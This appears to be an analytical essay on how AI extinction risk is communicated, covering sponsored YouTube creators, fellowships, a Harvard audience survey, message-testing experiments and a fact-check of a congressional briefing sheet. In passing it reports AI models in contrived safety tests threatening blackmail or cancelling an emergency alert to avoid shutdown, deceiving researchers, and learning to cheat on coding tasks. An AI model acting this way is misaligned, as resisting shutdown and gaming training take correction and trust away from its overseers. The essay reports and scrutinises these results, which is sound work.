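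In the summer of 2026, fans noticed a phrase in one of Green's videos that chatbots often use, and he apologised for relying too heavily on ChatGPT as a research aid (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm mortified'*). Scientific American reports that AI had not written the phrase. The apology did not concern the SciShow episode, but the affair led another YouTuber, Adam Ragusea, to ask what professional standards apply to fact-based videos, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). That question also applies to sponsored videos, because a presenter who covers many subjects cannot read deeply about each and depends on whoever or whatever collects the material. If a campaign group collects it, the presenter may not notice what is missing.

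### A presenter who could not check the answers

The host of *Superintelligent AI: Cutting Through the Noise*, a 2026 interview with Miotti, usually debunks claims such as that the Earth is flat or that vaccines cause autism. He had ended an earlier video by sending viewers to ControlAI, and he told Miotti that he knew "so little about tech".

Miotti said that in 2023 the heads of all the main AI companies had signed a letter recognising an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". Meta's leaders had not signed, and the signatories had called for the risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war, without saying that the two dangers were equally large. The host did not correct either point and said that the letter seemed to show something close to a consensus, although experts are divided.

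The host also mistakenly thought that an AI system that tried to preserve itself must be sentient. Miotti corrected him, saying that the danger depends on what a system can do, regardless of whether it experiences anything. Talking to a well-informed campaigner can therefore improve a generalist's explanation on some points, but is less likely to do so where the campaigner has an interest in the answer.

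The host told viewers that he did not know what his own position was, and that he could not refute one side of the AI debate as he would refute a flat-Earther. He put several common objections to Miotti, a campaigner, including that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their value. He had no sceptic there to respond to Miotti's answers.

### Fellowships and grants

Campaigners also train creators. The Frame Fellowship, held in San Francisco from January to March 2026, chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, at least some had never covered AI safety, including one who had until recently made videos about romance novels. During the eight-week programme, each fellow had to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's impact on society.

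The rule specifies the subject but lets fellows reach their own conclusions. Job losses qualify as a topic, as does catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and work. About 70 per cent of her audience are women, and many belong to the African diaspora. She said that they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

Other influences on the fellows are less neutral. A fellow's appeal for funds on Manifund lists ControlAI among the programme's partners. Frame Fellowship's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* names mentors such as Robert Miles and the team behind AI in Context, the channel that released the AI 2027 film. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* lists past engagement with AI safety as one of the criteria for the second group, whose programme ran from September to November 2026. A newcomer to the programme will meet many people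 who know the research, and probably few who think the risk is negligible.

Frame Fellowship reports that its first group produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, about 27,000 each, but it has not published comparable figures for what viewers learned. Supporters of such programmes tend to think about the price of attention. Mox, one of Frame's organisers, described a creators' fellowship as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", at about two hours of viewing per dollar. A separate proposal on Manifund was to pay 100 creators for about 275 videos with a budget of $55,000. The promised price was $3.90 to $5 per 1,000 views, which the proposal compared with $10 to $30 for traditional advertising. That budget allows at most $200 a video, which would not pay for much time reading research papers.

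The Future of Life Institute has a larger budget. Its Digital Media Accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and the application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) records that it also recommended a $250,000 grant to engage storytellers in the mass media. *Digital Media Accelerator* says that AI companies are "recklessly racing" to build systems they cannot control, so an applicant who wanted to argue that the danger is exaggerated would probably not expect a grant.

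### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Creators need viewers as well as funders, and some facts attract far more viewers than others. Drew Spartz runs Species, a channel about AI safety with more than 300,000 subscribers. At a Frame event attended by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then found another detail deep in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". He said the video later reached 10 million views.

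Spartz's detail came from a scenario written by Anthropic's researchers, in which a fictional executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the AI model could cancel the emergency alert. Many of the models they tested canceled it. The researchers called the scenario contrived. The paper's most shocking result came from its most artificial test, which viewers could not learn from a one-word title.

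Even if every creator is honest, the incentive may eventually leave the public knowing a long paper mainly by its most extreme detail. A creator can choose which details to feature and try one title after another with almost no effort. YouTube tends to recommend a video more widely when more people click on it, so the creator keeps the title that does best, and other creators copy it.

The detail can then lose its context as other generalists repeat it. In the interview with Miotti, the science presenter told his viewers that all the major AI models had shown a "tendency" to blackmail or even murder people. He later said that the scenarios were highly specific, and tests in such scenarios are weak evidence of a tendency. The same is true of the tests in the Apollo Research paper that ControlAI's adviser recommended.

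The pressure may be stronger on YouTube than in health news, where British researchers found little evidence that exaggerated press releases won more coverage. But this is only one video, the numbers are Spartz's own, and videos can become popular for reasons unrelated to their titles. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over the world because, he said, telling stories evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

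Simple language does not have to be misleading. At the same event, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, advised creators to drop jargon such as "mesa-optimizers" because people outside the field don't know what it means. He tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die." Ladish is a researcher giving his own opinion, and listeners can ask him for his reasons. A creator who repeated the line after eight weeks of training might not be able to answer the same questions well.

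John Sherman's case shows how this can go wrong for an organisation. Sherman worked in television and knew nothing about AI until a few years ago. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the Center for AI Safety made him its director of public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said that he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The Center, which had published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of experts, had to disown his remark.

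### The dispute over paid messages

Brown and the fromjason.xyz critic both suspect that ControlAI helps the AI industry, because they think talk of extinction makes the technology look powerful and distracts from present harms. The fromjason.xyz critic adds that licensing would drive out open models and leave the market to a few large companies. People close to the industry make nearly the opposite accusation. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI.

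ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which several of these companies are openly trying to build, so it seems unlikely to be speaking for them. Miotti makes this argument in *Superintelligent AI* and says that a ban would cut the companies' valuations. A badly designed licence could still favour large companies, but that would not show that they control ControlAI. The wider movement does have some financial ties to one developer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

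The more convincing criticism is that the money pays for videos that present one faction's view of a disputed question. The newspaper reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, though it cites no survey. People who watch the sponsored videos may never learn that such experts exist. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI & Digital Policy promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said that money on both sides has polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights.

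Some sympathisers have doubts too. One reader of Rational Animations' *RA x ControlAI video* liked the film but wished it had ended with general advice, which they thought would age better and be less likely to betray viewers' trust than an appeal to support ControlAI. Someone replied, agreeing that general advice would have lasted longer. The organisers of another fellowship, raising money on Manifund, wanted more varied donors so that their fellows would not worry about being too closely associated with one organisation or perspective.

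In Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a badly run popular campaign could damage what he considers the movement's main strengths, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. He is also wary of explaining extinction risk to people who lack the background to contribute productively. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded Frame, replies that the basic idea is not hard and that he can explain it to his parents. Singh is probably right about that, but Leicht's concern about background is more serious when a creator has to judge whether an experiment supports a video's title.

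The funders mainly argue in their defence that the public would otherwise hear nothing about these risks. This is literally false, since the AI 2027 film reached millions of people without an outside channel and newspapers regularly cover warnings about AI. It is more plausible that some audiences would hear nothing. Oganah's followers, for example, may not read those newspapers or look for a film about superintelligence. The marketing group Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Campaigners can interpret this as a lack of awareness that they should address, while critics can interpret it as a sign that sponsors are pushing a subject that people consider less urgent than their jobs.

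The AI industry also spends money on creators. Sundance Institute's *Artist Accelerator* includes a fellowship for up to 12 media artists over three years to explore how AI can be used in art, with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. Another fellowship, backed by a fund at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and with OpenAI among its collaborators, offers creators eight weeks of training with AI tools. Both fellowships give creators reasons to see AI as useful and normal, though neither asks them to argue that it is safe.

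The industry's political spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would need more than 60 years to spend that much. The comparison is imperfect because the network spends on elections, not on explaining AI.

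## A researcher and a science educator on one stage at Harvard

The science presenter who interviewed Miotti could not check the answers he got. A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 partly addressed this problem by giving the questioner time to prepare. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and is its associate director of science education, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and audience questions took another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the evening and its effect on the audience's opinions.

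Soares made the case as a specialist, and Kestin asked what a thoughtful outsider would ask. A generalist in that role needs to know which questions are worth asking, even without being able to answer them. Before the event, Kestin collected counterarguments and common questions from colleagues inside and outside universities and from people who work on AI safety. One question was whether large language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human values better.

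Kestin's work at Harvard focuses on AI and its implications, so he is not a typical generalist. But any presenter with a week's notice could borrow questions from specialists as he did. The format's weakness is that Soares was the only specialist on stage. No sceptical researcher was there to assess his answers to objections to his own case, and a well-prepared questioner may not be able to judge them.

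### How the audience's estimates changed

In an anonymous survey before and after the event, audience members estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

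About 180 people attended and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The change depended on how much respondents had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
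| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, in their own view | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew the subject well and people who didn't gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. If so, the counterarguments had the most effect on the people who least needed to hear them. But only two experts changed their answers, and the experts' four-point drop could be entirely due to each of those two choosing the next range down.

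The newcomers' result is firmer, though it rests on nine people who changed their answer, all upward. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine going up would have been 1 in 512, so random movement is a poor explanation. Kestin and Soares therefore report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift. Little else could have changed their minds in an hour, so the event almost certainly caused the shift. It is less clear how much of the shift came from the arguments and how much from the mood of the room or a wish to agree with the speaker. A control group that answered the same survey before and after a talk on another subject would have helped to rule out the effect of being asked twice.

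The audience was also unusual. The survey quoted the sentence from the Statement on AI Risk, and 93 per cent agreed with it before Soares spoke, compared with 70 per cent in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40 per cent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, four were undergraduates and half worked outside universities. Another 40 answered only the first, and they may have been less impressed. The two men on stage also wrote the paper, and one was presenting his own book. They acknowledge most of the problems with the sample and the survey.

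After the event, the Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk was 70 per cent, the midpoint of a range from 60 to 80. The estimate includes outcomes short of extinction and applies only if nobody restrains the companies, though a hurried reporter could easily mistake it for the chance of extinction alone. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that condition, gave a median of 5 per cent.

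### Whether newcomers should feel surer

The survey also asked people how confident they were in their estimates, on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"). The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02. It rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject.

The rise in confidence could be a gain, since people who were guessing beforehand have some reason to feel more confident after an hour of argument. Kestin and Soares interpret the rise as a sense of greater clarity, partly because people who raised their risk estimates also tended to become more confident. However, the correlation was fairly weak (0.29), and an audience swayed by a good speaker would show the same pattern.

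The rise looks more like a cause for concern, because the newcomers had heard one researcher's side of a question that divides researchers, and everyone who changed their view had moved towards his. Learning how much experts disagree should usually make a person less sure of any particular number. A clear talk can also make people feel they understand more than they do, as Harry Collins warned about his own account of physics. How serious this is depends on where the newcomers started, which Kestin and Soares do not report. A rise from 1 to 1.8 would be harmless, but one from 3 to 3.8 after a single evening would be harder to justify.

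The confidence scores can show whether people changed their beliefs, but not whether they understood the reasons for and against those beliefs well enough to explain them and apply them to a new case. Someone can raise their estimate by 20 points without being able to say why. A test of knowledge would have been more informative. Kestin could have asked people to write down the main argument and the best objection to it, which would have taken about five minutes.

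Explanations can also make people feel that they know less. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave Americans a short text about either the energy AI uses or the energy it can save. Both texts lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge by about four to five points out of 100. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the readers had not put the two sides together before. This does not contradict the Harvard result, because feeling informed is different from feeling confident in an estimate. Someone who discovers that a subject is more complicated than they thought has still learned something, even if they then rate their knowledge lower.

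### Whether it matters who is speaking

Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether the messenger affects people's views. They randomly assigned 2,142 people to a control group or to one of four texts, either positive or negative, from either a scientist or a news outlet. They then asked participants whether AI would be good or bad for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100.

The positive text raised the score by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI. However, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so it relied on their authority. The experiment suggests that a generalist who relays experts accurately can be as persuasive as the experts, but not that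 a generalist can be as persuasive without citing them.

An experiment on other policies had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written did not reduce the effect.

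Neither experiment concerned extinction, a subject on which readers are less able to judge the content and may depend more on the speaker's reputation. Specialists may have a weaker reputation than they expect. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, an American survey study, found that people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. Opinions did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI.

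*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two preregistered experiments that messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. A communicator cannot honestly use such messages to warn about extinction, because experts disagree about how likely it is.

Citing famous people can also fail to persuade. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages by turning a dial. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the names with the story of the Hugging Face breach, which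 most participants had not heard of, and reported "a sizable persuasive effect".

The comparison was not randomised. Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, and the breach was in the news. Engagious also tested only company heads, whom people may suspect of advertising their products. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google, might have done better with conservatives. The result is still a reason to be cautious about opening every explanation with a list of signatories, as ControlAI does with parliamentarians.

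None of this work compares a celebrity with an ordinary citizen as the source of the same warning about extinction. The Harvard survey, the energy experiment and the focus groups also recorded only people's immediate reactions. A campaigner who needs people to remember an argument until an election would want to know how they answered a month later.

### What goes into the message

The Harvard audience became more worried even after hearing objections. A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a research group, had a different result, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a summary written by an AI model. When people read counterarguments alongside arguments for AI risk, more of them lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by only 1.3 per cent on average. Reading objections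 may be different from hearing an author answer them in person, and the Harvard audience had chosen to come. Estimates in the survey also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons, which is another reason to treat the exact Harvard figures with caution.

Tabi Ward led an experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Half the stories followed one named victim and half gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one person raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The difference was 0.06, which is small on any ordinary rating scale.

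Extinction has no past victims, but campaigners can still make a future danger vivid. Ward's most compelling story followed a fictional victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. The usual risk is that readers will mistake an easily imagined event for a probable one.

### Jobs and children, or extinction

Some campaigners think the public should hear less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people are more likely to act on harms they already recognise. They say that nearly three years of prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release have produced no mass movement, and offer three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects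 in the case of AI.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Jobs ranked first, children ranked near the top, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

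The survey is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but weaker evidence about which would mobilise them. One message has to come last in a forced choice even if every message would move people, and nobody in the survey had to sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole score for mental health. Jobs was the winning theme, but although people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the danger with politics.

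A more basic objection is that talking about jobs changes the subject. Someone who hears that AI may take their job has learned nothing about how people could lose control of it. The resulting laws may not help either, since retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots would do nothing to stop a dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to rules that also cover more dangerous systems. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicides, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability. They compare this with the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they admit that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions", and say that communicators would have to deliberately connect the everyday harms to wider rules.

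The argument for emphasizing concrete harms is therefore stronger for someone who wants a particular law than for someone who wants the public to understand extinction risk. Engagious found that its participants supported six policies, including incident reporting and government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner for those policies may not need to mention extinction. But a campaigner who believes extinction is the main reason for them, and hides this, misleads the audience about the campaign's purpose.

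Many people who work on present harms make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. A Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts the public. In three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 people, some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

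The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a possible sign of distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in a larger third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check earlier results.

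Individuals can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can find time to debate both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the causal claims about these larger effects. For example, supposing that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment in AI and the alarm is simpler than supposing, as critics do, that talk of extinction drives the investment.

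Message tests can also go out of date. Trippenbach and colleagues ran theirs nine months before the Hugging Face breach, when there was no comparable incident to cite in a warning about loss of control. Engagious' August script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the breach, and then catastrophe. It worked with men and women of both political leanings. Many participants were horrified, and they brought up films including *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They had become more worried, but Engagious does not report whether anyone could explain how the breach differed from loss of control.

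## A briefing sheet for Congress and how its claims aged

In April 2026 Alon Torres published two documents for volunteers who meet members of Congress or their staff. *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026) is a four-page handout to leave with the office. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is a single page for the volunteer, with a timetable for a 30-minute meeting, replies to common objections and a list of "key stats to drop". In *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (2026), Torres credits some of the material to ControlAI and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

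Volunteers open with the signatories of the Statement on AI Risk, as ControlAI's advisers do in Britain, and then explain how developers train AI and why nobody can guarantee its safety. They finish by asking for briefings from the intelligence services and ControlAI, a ban on superintelligence through the national security agencies, and an international treaty. Few volunteers have time to trace every figure to its source, so they depend on Torres having done so and on the figures still being correct on the day of the meeting.

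### Ten claims checked against their sources

The ten claims below come from the two documents and include results from polls by Gallup and the AI Policy Institute. The verdicts for April are based on what a careful person could have known then. The rows are ordered roughly by how long each kind of claim stays current, longest first.

| Subject | Claim | Original source | April 2026 | December 2026 |
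|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI is "grown, not built", and its creators don't fully understand it | Essay by Connor Leahy and others, 2024 | Accurate | Still accurate |
| Actors | 695+ people signed the Statement on AI Risk, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Names accurate, total not verified | Same |
| Actors | The advice draws on "140+ congressional briefings" | García Martínez, 2026 | Wrong: the briefings were British | Still wrong |
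| Law | There are no federal safety requirements for AI development | None given | Broadly accurate | Still broadly accurate, but needs more context |
| Public opinion | 97% agree that AI should be subject to safety rules | Gallup poll, 2025 | Accurate | Accurate as a 2025 result |
| Public opinion | 73% support mandatory government approval before release | AI Policy Institute poll, 2025 | Oversimplified | Same |
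| Expert estimates | Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25% | Interview, 2023 | Out of date | Out of date |
| Expert estimates | Experts disagree only about how large the risk is, and "even the floor is 10%" | None given | Wrong | Still wrong |
| Capabilities | AI can complete 12-hour tasks half the time | METR, early 2026 | Accurate as a central estimate for software tasks | Too low for the best models on the same kind of test |
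| Capabilities | In safety tests, models have deceived researchers and resisted shutdown | Company and research reports, 2025–26 | Accurate, but short of context | Accurate, but incomplete |

Three of the ten claims were already wrong or out of date in April, so more frequent updates would not have been enough. The most damaging is the 10 per cent floor, because volunteers use it to answer a staffer who points out that experts disagree. The International AI Safety Report confirms that they do. The 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned in the Harvard paper had a median of 5 per cent, so at least half of those researchers gave a figure below Torres's floor.

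### How long each kind of claim lasts

Claims about how developers train models last longest. The claim that developers do not fully understand their own models was sound in April and still is. In December Nat Purser, who works on AI audits, told AP that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". The cheat sheet weakens the claim by adding that AI's creators understand "~3%", an offhand guess that nobody can check. The figure comes from a podcast in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "maybe" they understood 3 per cent, as García Martínez records in her 2025 talking points.

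A claim about what someone did stays true. The company heads signed the statement in 2023, even if they later change jobs or stop agreeing with it. A total such as "695+" is also fairly safe, because it is a minimum and new signatures cannot make it wrong. The job titles beside the names are more likely to become outdated.

The error about congressional briefings came from misreading a source. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings for British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. Torres's cheat sheet adds that one in three "took a public stance", but that rate comes from García Martínez's first account, written when she had briefed about half as many. An American volunteer could easily tell a congressional aide that a third of the members of Congress who heard this pitch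 had signed up. The British statement also did not call for the ban that Torres's volunteers request.

Claims about the law go out of date on a specific day, which a volunteer can often predict. By April the White House had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither step required developers to make their models safe. In December the main bills were pending and the September accord was voluntary, so "zero federal safety requirements" was still a fair description of federal law. But a volunteer who said only this would have sounded poorly informed to an aide who knew that the White House had given developers until 31 December to hire auditors.

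Torres's claim that a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer is harder to defend, because it leaves out state laws. Broadband Breakfast cites an industry count of 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025. Many of these have little to do with the most advanced models, but developers still must obey those that apply to them.

The Gallup figure of 97 per cent is accurate, but it was nearly a year old when Torres used it, and both opinions and poll questions change. Fieldwork took place from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to a machine-made source check on Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. A bigger problem than the figure's age is that it leaves out who people thought should make the rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that only 54 per cent thought the US government should create rules for AI companies,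 while 53 per cent thought companies should work together on shared rules. A member of Congress who heard only the 97 per cent figure might conclude that nearly everyone wanted a federal law.

The other two polls have similar problems. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* shows that the 73 per cent chose a package that combined safety measures and security standards with approval by a government board. Some of them may have wanted the standards more than the board. The cheat sheet also prints "64% support" beside its request to ban superintelligence through the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies. That figure comes from a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, which found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, so it does not show support for giving the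 job to those agencies.

Expert estimates can change within months. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023. The estimate probably comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, a long interview with a chapter on the probability of catastrophe. Amodei said that something could go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Torres puts a shorter version in quotation marks, as if it were Amodei's exact words.

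In September 2025, seven months before Torres published the sheet, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The old range in the sheet therefore made him sound slightly less worried than he was. On the last page, Torres also attributes the range to "the CEOs building these systems", although it was one man's estimate. The sheet quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". According to Axios, he began that sentence by saying he was optimistic about such scenarios.

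By November some specialists were giving warnings that would have seemed extreme in April. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, as saying that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would happen in 2027 "after all". Most people in the AI safety community still thought the most extreme risks were years away, and many outside it rejected the argument altogether. A volunteer who said in December that "experts" had become more alarmed would need to say which ones.

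The first phrase in the handout to go out of date was "This month", which introduces a safety test in the list of reasons to act now. It was out of date on 1 May. The same line calls the tested model Anthropic's "newest", which is true only until the next release, and the third page calls it an earlier version of the company's most capable model.

The laboratory results don't go out of date, but they need context. A volunteer who presents results from specially designed tests as everyday behaviour will be wrong whenever they say it. Torres also writes that the models behaved this way without anyone training or instructing them to. That cannot be true of every item on the page, because Torres describes one model as having learned to cheat during training on coding tasks.

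### Four ways a claim goes out of date

A figure can become outdated because the world has changed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of Americans now describe themselves as at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. A change of eight points would not ruin most arguments, but a figure for AI capability can double in the same time or less.

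A claim that something has not happened yet can become false overnight. Nearly all the examples of dangerous behaviour in the opening summary of Torres's handout came from tests. Torres did not write that such behaviour happened only in tests, but a volunteer could have said so to reassure a nervous aide. That answer was wrong after the breach of Hugging Face in July. The House of Lords Library's sentence about AI systems being unable to undermine human control had the same weakness. Torres's claim about federal requirements will also become false if Congress passes one of the pending bills.

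Laws and actors also change. Lau and colleagues recount that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later. A sheet printed in between naming his successor would have been correct for less than two weeks. In September Paul Christiano, a researcher known for warnings about loss of control, joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anyone who had been quoting him as an outside critic of the companies then had to describe him differently.

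Finally, a source can revise its finding even when nothing in the world has changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models with a new set of tasks. The published numbers changed, although most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. The AI Futures Project has also moved its AI 2027 dates several times, and the International AI Safety Report has had updates between editions.

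### How quickly a capability figure falls behind

Torres's figure of 12 hours is the time horizon, at a 50 per cent success rate, of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures these horizons using more than a hundred software tasks. The handout gives the success rate but omits that the tasks involve software.

If the best models' time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months, so a figure that is t months old is too low by that factor. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is about 2.8 after six months and 8 after twelve.

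| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 10 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

By December, Torres's figure was about ten months old, counting from the model's release rather than the sheet's printing. If the trend had continued, the best models would by then have had a time horizon of about 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, 68 hours if every four months and 121 hours if every three. These are extrapolations, and METR's tasks are too short to test them well.

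Estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's older estimate was seven months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that growth has sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Torres gives 3.8 months and appears to credit researchers at MIT. The handout describes their work as a "17,000-person study" in one place and as 17,000 evaluations in another, which are not equivalent because one person can make many evaluations.

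The measurements are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. OpenAI's o3, released about ten months earlier, had a horizon of about two hours. Going from two hours to the 12 estimated for Opus 4.6 takes about 2.6 doublings, or roughly one every four months. The doubling time would be about seven months at the lower end of Cotra's interval and two at the upper end. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than this two-model comparison, but it still depends on how METR does the fitting. In March, METR (2026) calculated that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, to about seven hours.

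Some recent evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. According to Mother Jones, METR found in November that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check the conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

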